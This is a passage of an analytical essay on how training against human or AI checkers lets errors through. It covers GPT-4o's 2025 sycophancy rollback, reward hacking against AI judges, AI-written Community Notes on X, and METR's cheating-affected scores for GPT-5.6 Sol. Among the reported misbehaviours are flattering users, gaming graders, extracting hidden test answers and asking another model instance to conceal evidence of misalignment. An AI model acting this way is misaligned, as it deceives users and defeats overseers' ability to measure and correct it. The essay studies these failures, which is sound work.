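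The reply is partly right about oversight, since a person supervising a very capable system may well lack the evidence that would settle a question. But it changes what the reading experiment is about. The paper presented its setup as a standard pipeline, and readers took the figures as a measure of what ordinary RLHF does to human judgement. The reading results are better evidence for a narrower claim, that if the reward depends only on persuasiveness and the model cannot find the truth, training will produce arguments that persuade people who do have the text in front of them. The programming result holds up better because nobody has overturned it, though it also depends on a limited reward, which checked only two easy tests.

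### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues mention that real products have already learned from user feedback to mislead people. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

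OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals in training, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

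Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI went with the test results over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

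OpenAI says its user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The figures misled the company partly because it had just begun training on thumbs data, and then used thumbs data to judge whether the training had gone well. A model trained to win users' approval will do well on a test that measures their approval. The testers' unease was vague, but it was more informative than it seemed because nobody had trained the model to satisfy those testers.

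*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that, after the release, users complained that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher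 quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, welcomed the openness but thought that using such data at all was risky.

The case shows the incentive affecting a product used by hundreds of millions of people, without any of the faults in Wen and colleagues' reading setup. However, OpenAI did not report whether the new model made more false statements or whether users believed more of them. The problem came to light within days because flattery is easy to recognise and appeared in many conversations. A training change that made GPT-4o slightly better at defending wrong answers about, say, drug interactions would have been much harder for users to notice.

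### Annotators and users

Most RLHF relies on paid annotators, and what happened with users may not happen with them. An annotator has instructions, some time and permission to look things up, and has no stake in being told that a business plan is brilliant. The developer can test annotators on questions with known answers and drop those who do badly, as Wen and colleagues did. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is rating a conversation about their own life, often in a second or two. But users sometimes know things that annotators do not, such as whether the program ran.

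Annotators do lean towards agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing human preference data that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. It also sets out a formal result from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) on how training enlarges such a lean. The direction of change depends on the covariance, in the original model, between agreeing with the user and scoring well. If a share *p* of the original answers agree, and those answers score Δ higher on average than the rest, a small amount of optimisation β changes the share by about

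β × p × (1 − p) × Δ

Even a mild preference among raters can greatly increase how often a model agrees with users. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers agree with the user, and that each scores half a point more than an answer that disagrees. By the formula that turns scores into preferences, raters would pick the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. Let β stand for how hard the developer optimises, so that it rises as the penalty for straying from the original model falls. Training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the half-point difference in score. With the raters' preference unchanged, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 41% at β = 1 and to 84% at β = 5.

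This mechanism could operate on annotators' ratings, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* itself cautions that the evidence for it in real models is mostly observational, and that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both drive the increase in sycophancy. Annotators who prefer an agreeable answer also may not have been fooled by it, since they may know it is too kind and mark it as better anyway.

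*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides evidence closer to deception by comparing a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test set about marketplaces, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These measures of the model's language don't show how many of the misleading answers a careful annotator would have accepted as correct.

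Other studies show that annotators are easy to sway even when no one has trained a model on their verdicts. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), reasons written by GPT-4o for or against an answer shifted people's judgements of how plausible it was. The researchers had picked GPT-4o because annotators in a small preliminary study found its reasons the most convincing, so the model had already been selected for persuasiveness on a small scale. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters missed 91% of the cases in which researchers had secretly swapped their stated preferences. These results, along with Jain and colleagues' experiments in which raters followed the AI's mistakes, suggest that annotators have blind spots a model could learn to exploit through training.

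The clearest measurements of models exploiting a checker's mistakes come from experiments with AI judges, where researchers can compare every verdict with a better one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong AI checker. The weak checker agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92%. The models improved, but they also exploited the checkers' mistakes. The strong checker reduced this exploitation, but throughout training the panel rejected a noticeable share of the points that checker newly awarded. This result is probably the best guide to what a competent team of annotators would experience, with the model improving but by less than its scores suggest.

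An experiment that settled the matter for annotators would give them and the reward model all the evidence, train a current model on their verdicts, and then have new people judge its wrong answers. None of these works did all of that. The incentive to please users has already produced a bad release. For annotators, the evidence suggests that training favours agreeable and persuasive answers, but how much it affects their ability to spot errors is uncertain because the reading figures from Wen and colleagues are in doubt.

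### Politicians adapt too

A sceptic might say that none of this is special to AI. Politicians also learn what fact-checkers catch, and after a few bad ratings they may turn to vaguer claims, or to true statistics chosen to mislead. The objection has a basis in economic theory. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people responsible for several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems.

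Wang and Huang's model divides the quality of an output into several dimensions, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent has limited effort to spread among them. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. At 0 the agent cares only about real quality, and at 1 only about the score. The agent weights a covered dimension by a mixture of its real importance and the reward attached to it, and an uncovered dimension by its real importance multiplied by (1 − λ). Wang and Huang prove that the agent will therefore put too little effort, or at best the right amount, into the uncovered dimensions.

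Politicians and AI models can both fit this description, but with very different values of λ. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, but the score covers only one, with a reward equal to its importance. Suppose also that quality grows with the square root of effort. Ideally, each dimension gets half the effort. The uncovered one still gets about 45% at λ = 0.1, but only 1% at λ = 0.9. Wang and Huang's proof compares the agent with an ideal one, not with the agent before training, so it is compatible with a model that improves a great deal, like the one in Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, even though the neglect of the uncovered dimension grows with λ.

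A politician can dispute or ignore a fact-checker's verdict, and may accept a bad rating for a false claim that wins votes. RLHF, by contrast, directly adjusts a model to raise its score, and the main constraint is a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point.

A model in training also gets feedback far more often than a politician gets it from fact-checkers. Trump had made his claim about crime at least ten times before PolitiFact rated it, and one rating for ten statements gives a speaker little to learn from. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models against AI judges in runs of 300 steps with 256 attempts per step, so each run produced 76,800 scored attempts. As a check on the method, the researchers rigged one judge to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. The model began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after about 38,400 attempts.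 By then the judge had accepted only about 300 answers without the box.

Fact-checkers can also adapt when a speaker changes tactics. If a politician switches to misleading statistics, a journalist or a rival organisation can notice the pattern and start checking the statistics. A reward model normally stays fixed during a training run, so the model being trained has the whole run to find the reward model's weaknesses. If somebody notices what went wrong, developers can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model between runs, which brings RLHF closer to the exchange between politicians and journalists.

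The objection is right about the direction of the effect. Over many years, a political party's public statements may drift towards whatever fact-checkers let pass. Fact-checking is protected because the drift is slow and speakers care about more than passing fact-checks. Those protections would disappear if a campaign generated thousands of versions of a claim and kept the ones an automated fact-checker approved. Something similar is already possible on X, where developers can tune AI-written notes to the ratings they receive.

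## Community Notes after AI systems began writing the notes

Since September 2025, AI systems have written a growing share of the Community Notes on X, while volunteers still rate them. X has also trained at least one of these systems on what raters found helpful. Like most fact-checking, Community Notes still has public evidence and a varied group of checkers, but its most prolific writer is now an AI system that adapts to the people who check its notes.

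### How a note gets published

Contributors mark a proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's scoring algorithm counts these as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide, so the algorithm fits a formula that predicts each rating. Li and colleagues explain its terms in their proposal for AI-written notes:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r is the rating that user u gives note n, μ is how favourably people rate notes in general, and i_u is how generous this user tends to be. The product f_u·f_n represents viewpoint, and is positive when the user's outlook matches the note's slant and negative when they clash. The algorithm estimates f_u from past ratings, without data on anyone's political affiliation, though in practice f_u lines up closely with political leaning. Whatever remains goes into the note's intercept, i_n, which is its helpfulness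 score. X shows the note publicly if i_n passes a set threshold.

Suppose that μ is 0.5, that all users are equally generous (i_u = 0), and that f_u is −1 for users on the left and +1 for users on the right. Note A gets 100 ratings. All 90 from the left are "helpful" and all 10 from the right are "not helpful", so its average is 0.9. The formula reproduces these ratings exactly with f_n = −0.5 and i_n = 0:

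Left: 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

Right: 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

Each side gives Note B 50 ratings, 40 of them "helpful". Its average is only 0.8, but the ratings don't differ by viewpoint, so the best fit is f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.3. Note B has the higher score although a smaller share of its raters found it helpful.

The real algorithm also pulls every i_n towards zero with a fixed strength, so a note with few ratings cannot score highly. In a simplified version with a pull of strength 5, Note B's score after n ratings is 0.3 × n / (n + 5), or 0.15 after 5 ratings and 0.29 after 100. In effect, a note needs about 10 ratings to be rated helpful and about 5 to be rated not helpful. All other notes stay marked "needs more ratings".

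The Community Notes formula has no term for truth. Requiring agreement between the two sides protects well against errors that please one of them, because someone on the other side has a motive to object. It protects less well against an error that favours neither side, such as a wrong date for a video of a flood.

### A proposal to train writers on the ratings

In their June 2025 proposal, Li and colleagues left the rating to humans because they thought trust in Community Notes depends much more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them.

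The developer would also use the ratings to train the AI writers, through reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Unlike the reward model in ordinary RLHF, the one in RLCF would predict how users with different viewpoints would each rate a note. The developer would combine these predictions into an expected i_n, the note's helpfulness score, and train the writer to raise it.

Li and colleagues' worry about polished notes applies most to a writer trained in this way, which may learn to be convincing without being right. They call this "helpfulness hacking". Better models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Li and colleagues expected a writer trained only on the predicted score to settle into one bland, inoffensive style, and suggested rewarding novelty as well. They also worried that AI systems would produce more notes than volunteers could rate, and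 that human writers would lose interest.

### From a pilot to half of all visible notes

X announced the AI writers in July 2025 and admitted the first on 2 September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at X, describe the entry test in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Some of them also helped write the 2025 proposal. A new AI writer submits 50 trial notes. At least 95% of the notes must have links that load, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A small model called ClaimOpinion, trained on past ratings, then scores whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. No part of the test compares the notes with what the linked pages say.

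The share of notes written by AI grew slowly at first. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of visible notes each day. One of them, which X had randomly named Zesty Walnut Grackle, had 1,143 published notes since 1 September, the most of any contributor that autumn, according to Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* (2025). AI writers produced 8,109 notes in February 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to a count by the online publication Indicator.

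Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours and runs an AI note writer herself, reported in October that X itself operates the six AI accounts that dominate note writing. Indicator described the operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, which now looks wrong for the largest accounts. Miller and colleagues' figures are consistent with DiResta's report. Between 2 and 29 June, X's own system, the Community Writer, which uses several accounts, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that gained helpful status. It submitted notes on nearly 39,000 posts in those four weeks. X has published the code and says the system faces the same entry test and limits as any other AI writer. But by June a single operator was responsible for most of the notes the public saw, whereas Li and colleagues had imagined many writers competing for raters' approval.

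### Do raters like the notes?

Three studies have compared AI writers with human ones on the live platform, and their headline figures conflict. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, analysed all 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and 23 March 2026, and reports in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) that X showed AI notes about twice as often as human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November to January and found that X showed its notes less often than human notes on the same posts.

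| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: all notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: only notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Li and Bakker: only ratings by people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of R Street's gap. AI writers can only work on posts that X gives them, mostly ones that users have already flagged, whereas people write notes on anything, including many cryptocurrency scams. R Street did not match the posts. Li and Bakker did, but their AI writer was at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to flag a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22, and fewer ratings mean a lower i_n.

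Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. They first found, in 108,169 individual ratings, that AI notes scored about 10 points higher among raters in the political centre, with a smaller advantage towards either extreme. They then reran X's algorithm using only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The average i_n was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones, a statistically significant difference. The differences in the last two rows of the table were not significant.

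AI notes had a modest advantage over human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, the person rated the AI note higher 54.4% of the time. This advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content, which the AI writer had no special tools to detect.

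R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes with a final verdict that raters judged helpful. It was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. Only about 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human notes had received a verdict, so the rate is weak evidence about the rest. Among raters who marked an AI note as not helpful, 50.6% gave "note not needed" as a reason. Some of these notes were factually accurate corrections of jokes.

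### The supply of raters

The surge in notes that Li and colleagues feared has arrived, but it has not simply overwhelmed the raters. Most notes already went without a verdict, and in R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for one. Human writers kept producing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. R Street calculated that AI notes received 304 ratings for each one that X showed, compared with 908 for human notes.

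X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, goes further to save ratings. One model predicts which posts are likely to attract a helpful note, and the system skips many of the others. Another model tracks ratings as they arrive and can delete a note after only three ratings if it looks likely to fail. In June, the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings.

R Street estimated that if volunteers reviewed the 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings, X would show about 6,193 of them. The estimate assumes these notes are as good as the rated ones, but they may well be worse, since volunteers can skip notes that don't impress them.

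Saving raters' time by collecting fewer ratings also makes errors more likely to go unnoticed, which these figures don't measure. Suppose a note contains a subtle error and each rater has a 5% chance of spotting it. With 10 ratings, the chance that nobody spots it is 0.95^10, or 60%. With 100 ratings, it is 0.6%. Even if one rater does spot the error, a single objection may not be enough to stop the note.

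The effect on human writers is less clear. In June, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw a good AI note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that people had given up writing notes because the AI usually wrote one first.

### Are the notes accurate?

None of these studies checked whether the notes were true. R Street measures quality by raters' verdicts. Li and Bakker use individual ratings and i_n. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a study of notes that AI drafts and contributors then refine, also relies on i_n. These are sound measures of what raters think, but they cannot reveal an error that raters overlooked.

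Most of what is known about errors comes from journalists. In October 2025, Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston used footage from 2017. The BBC and the ratings company NewsGuard confirmed that the footage was new. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. CJR found many other AI notes that were wrong or lacked crucial context, including one that assumed Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in 2021. Raters did not approve that note either.

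These cases are mildly encouraging, since the raters did their job. But they are not a representative sample, and they involve errors a reader could spot easily. A false note that both sides had approved would look like any other published note.

Accurate notes can also fail to win raters' approval. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a rumour spread that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) describes about fifty notes written to correct it. X showed none of them because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could verify.

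The one good measurement of accuracy predates the AI writers. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Matthew Allen and others examined Community Notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Researchers could do the same for AI notes, and *GitSearch* (2026), a project on generating notes automatically, has a suitable form for human evaluators. Besides a helpfulness score, the form has separate questions on whether a note is correct and whether its sources exist, directly support it and are credible.

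The data are public, so checking the AI notes would take only labour. If people checked 300 randomly chosen AI notes that X had shown and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such notes were wrong. Finding the raters' false positive rate would take more work, because they would also have to count the wrong notes that raters rejected.

### Training, prompting and selection

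Most of the AI note writers whose makers have described them rely on prompts, written instructions to an existing model. Li and Bakker used one commercial model to search for evidence and another to write the note. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a similar chain of prompts. The bot also fetches the page that a note cites and checks that the text supports the note, a useful step that X's entry test lacks. X forbids developers to use its content to train or fine-tune large general-purpose models, so outsiders who want to adapt to the ratings mostly have to do it through prompts and filters.

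X's own Community Writer uses two models. Grok 4.20 works from a long prompt. The other, CN Grok, is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful, based on what they found helpful before. Miller and colleagues do not specify the training method, so it may or may not resemble the RLCF proposal, but the ratings now shape the model that writes the notes.

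Raters' past judgments also affect which drafts are submitted. Each model drafts up to three notes, and ClaimOpinion picks the best of each set. Another version of Grok, trained to predict which notes will gain helpful status, then rejects the unpromising ones. A separate filter compares each draft with the 100 most recent successes and the 100 most recent failures. In the largest feed of candidate posts, the system drafted notes on 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981, of which 946 ended up with a visible note. One step checks evidence by comparing images in the post with screenshots of the cited pages. But most of the filtering favours notes that resemble those raters have approved before, so selection can hide the errors raters tend to miss, even when no one trains the model that writes the notes.

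The limits on how many notes an AI writer can submit add to the pressure. They depend on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of its notes judged helpful minus the number judged not helpful, divided by all its eligible notes. A writer with a 10% hit rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate can submit 500. Doubling the hit rate raises the maximum daily surplus of notes judged helpful over those judged not helpful 20-fold, from 5 to 100.

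DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, shows how the scoring rule drew her bot away from the claims she had set out to check, even though she had trained no model. She built the bot to correct rumours about American elections, a subject on which raters seldom agree. To keep up its output, the bot began writing about health. Its notes on harmless matters such as the cause of body odour did well, but raters reacted very badly to notes saying that studies show COVID vaccines to be safe. Nothing in her account suggests that the bot's notes became less accurate.

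### What a link to the source is worth

Community Notes offers one solid argument that the fact-checking analogy fails. X has adjusted CN Grok to suit its raters on a large scale, while nobody adjusts a politician to suit PolitiFact. The other conditions have held up better. The disputed facts are mostly public, and outsiders such as NewsGuard can settle them. X publishes the notes and ratings, so anyone can look for missed errors. Every AI note in R Street's data had at least one link, compared with 87.8% of human notes. A rater who doubts a note can click on its link, whereas someone judging an AI system's account of its own reasoning has no comparable source to check.

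How much protection this gives depends on how many raters follow the links, which none of the studies measured. R Street's cost estimates assume a minute and a half per rating, but that is a guess. Raters ticked "cites good sources" in 59.2% of the "helpful" ratings on AI notes, but they could have done so after following the link or after only noticing the word Reuters. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for the human writers, so familiar names may be part of what persuades raters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges on the reading task had the full text and still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, although flaws in the experiment make the size of the effect uncertain.

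X already has the data for a better test. When drafts from both of its models pass every filter, the Community Writer submits the one from CN Grok, which was trained on raters' approval. On a random 10% of posts, it could also submit the draft from Grok 4.20, which only followed instructions. Those posts therefore have pairs of notes on the same subject. Independent checkers could open the sources for a few hundred of these pairs to see whether CN Grok's notes are more accurate or only better liked.

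## Counting the errors that get through: METR's three scores for one model

Nobody knows how many false Community Notes the raters have approved. Not knowing how many errors got through can also make a measurement unreliable, even when specialists run it and software does the scoring. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems' abilities, published three scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The score depends on how METR treats the runs in which the model cheated, and METR does not regard any of the three as robust.

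### What the hours mean

METR calls this score the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR expects a model to complete 50% of the time. It does not measure how long the model can work unattended, since AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score. For most tasks, METR hired skilled professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. If *t* is the human time, *h* the time horizon and *s* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve can be written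 as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

When *t* equals *h*, the model's probability of completing the task is one half. With *h* at 2 hours and *s* at 1, the model would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than *h* to estimate it accurately. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take from a few minutes to an entire day. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on this suite.

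METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect the rate.

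| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose the model attempts one task six times, succeeding honestly twice, cheating three times and failing once. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating runs are dropped and 83% if cheating counts as success. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model would have failed all three without cheating. Dropping them assumes it would have succeeded as often as in the other three runs, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time.

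Dropping runs also loses information. If a model cheats in all six runs of a task, that task disappears from the calculation. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain the upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not do honestly, dropping those runs removes failures and makes the model look better than it is.

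The usual method is the most cautious of the three, and Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. But a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. By comparison, when METR (2026) moved to this suite and new testing software in January, its new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the old confidence intervals.

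METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

### A longer suite in November

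METR has since updated the measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published their results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also say in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

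If a newer OpenAI model scores about 40 hours, 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol looks too high and 270 hours looks far too high. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed between the two measurements and METR may have handled cheating differently.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also added more open-ended work. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can grade such work, so METR must rely on human judgement, and any mistakes in that judgement become part of the score. METR had already found that agents did substantially worse on some tasks when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

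### Runs that nobody flagged

The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol assume that METR found all the cheating. METR normally looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. They can restore a run that was flagged by mistake, but a run that nobody flagged keeps its original score. Jain and colleagues' routing rule let the AI's confident mistakes through in the same way.

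Every scoring method counts an undetected cheat as a success. If the model cheats in all six runs of a task and the reviewers catch five, even the strictest method gives it a success rate of 17% instead of zero. The 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model could have done some tasks honestly, or too high, because some cheating went unnoticed.

METR had good evidence to work with, because OpenAI gave it the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had already detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI avoids training its models against what they write in their chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions.

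METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. METR reasons that because OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. The inference is fair for similar misbehaviour, but catching clumsy concealment is weak evidence that the monitors would catch skilful concealment.

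METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In incidents that OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. A drop in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model had become more honest or only better at hiding. The fall in rejections in the earlier calculation about training was ambiguous in the same way. METR believes that ordinary tests before release cannot settle which explanation is right, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

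### How fact-checkers learn about their mistakes

Fact-checkers don't know their own false positive rate either, since a list of corrections like PolitiFact's includes only errors that someone noticed. If FactCheck.org wrongly accepts a speaker's evidence and drops a false claim, it publishes no verdict that a reader could challenge.

One partial check is to compare the verdicts of different fact-checking organisations. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *'Fact-checking' fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. After allowing for small differences in ratings, they found only one pair of conflicting verdicts. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found less agreement between PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less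 on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated Half True or Mostly False.

The two findings are compatible, because treating small differences as agreement hides much of the disagreement that Lim found in the middle. Both studies could also compare only claims that two organisations had both checked, and Lim found few of these. In Lee and colleagues' collection, 749 pairs would account for about 7% of the articles. Two organisations are probably most likely to pick the same claim when it is popular and plainly false, which makes agreement easy.

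High agreement also doesn't mean high accuracy. If two checkers are each right on 90% of claims and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of claims and are right on 99% of those. If both instead rely on a single source that is wrong on 10% of claims, they always agree but are right only 90% of the time. Fact-checkers often do rely on the same sources. For example, anyone checking the president's claim about crime would soon have come to the FBI's figures and the Council on Criminal Justice's projection. Lee and colleagues' comparison would look the same even if 30 of those 749 shared verdicts were wrong in the same way.

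Fact-checkers also miss errors, although they usually have a better chance of finding them later than people overseeing AI do. Many AI errors still come to light, as when a program crashes or users complain about flattery. Errors are harder to find when an AI system's output is private or nothing that happens later will test it, and harder still if the developer has trained the system on its checkers' verdicts.

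### An estimate from two checkers

Two checkers who search the same material separately can estimate how many errors they have missed, even without knowing the right answers. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one checker finds 20 flaws in a long technical report, a second finds 15, and 10 flaws appear on both lists. The second checker found 10 of the first one's 20 flaws, which suggests that this checker finds about half of what is there. If so, the 15 flaws are half of the total:

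20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so an estimated 5 remain unseen. This estimate is shaky because the numbers are so small. If the lists had shared 8 flaws instead of 10, the estimate would be 37.5 flaws in total, with about 10 unseen. If they had shared 12, it would be 25 in total, with 2 unseen.

The calculation assumes that each checker is no more likely to find a flaw if the other has found it. Suppose the report contains another 20 flaws of a kind that neither checker can recognise. The lists and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the true total is 50, and 25 flaws remain unseen instead of 5.

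A milder blind spot has a similar effect. If two checkers like the one in the earlier calculation about training each catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and they check work with 40 errors, half of each kind, each finds 20 on average, and both find 16.4 of the same ones. The method then estimates about 24 errors, with fewer than one missed by both checkers, when both actually missed more than 16. If training shifts the mix to 10% obvious and 90% subtle errors, each checker finds 7.2 of the 40, both find 3.6 of the same ones, and the estimate falls to about 14. The method becomes less accurate as a model adapts to what its checkers miss.

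The estimate can also be too high. If one checker looks only at the statistics and the other only at the citations, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will give a very large total. A large estimate may therefore mean that the checkers were doing different jobs, just as a small one may mean that they think alike.

AI checkers are likely to give similar answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that shared weights, training data and training methods may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people. Two copies of one model would be a poor pair for this calculation, and models from two companies may not be much better if they were trained on much the same text.

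Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* when measuring how often AI reviewers overlook cheating by AI research agents. One panel of language models, given extra evidence, confirmed which runs were cheating. A second panel saw only the submitted code and the reported score, and its miss rate was the share of confirmed cases it let pass. The researchers note that the calculation leaves out any cheat both panels missed, so the reported miss rate may be too low.

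Suppose 100 runs involve cheating. The better-informed panel confirms 80 of them, and the other panel misses 4 of those 80, so the measured miss rate is 5%. If the other panel also missed all 20 unconfirmed runs, the real rate is 24%. The better-informed panel was nearly always unanimous about the cases it confirmed, but Huang and colleagues caution that this unanimity is not evidence that the panel was right.

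### Tests with the truth built in

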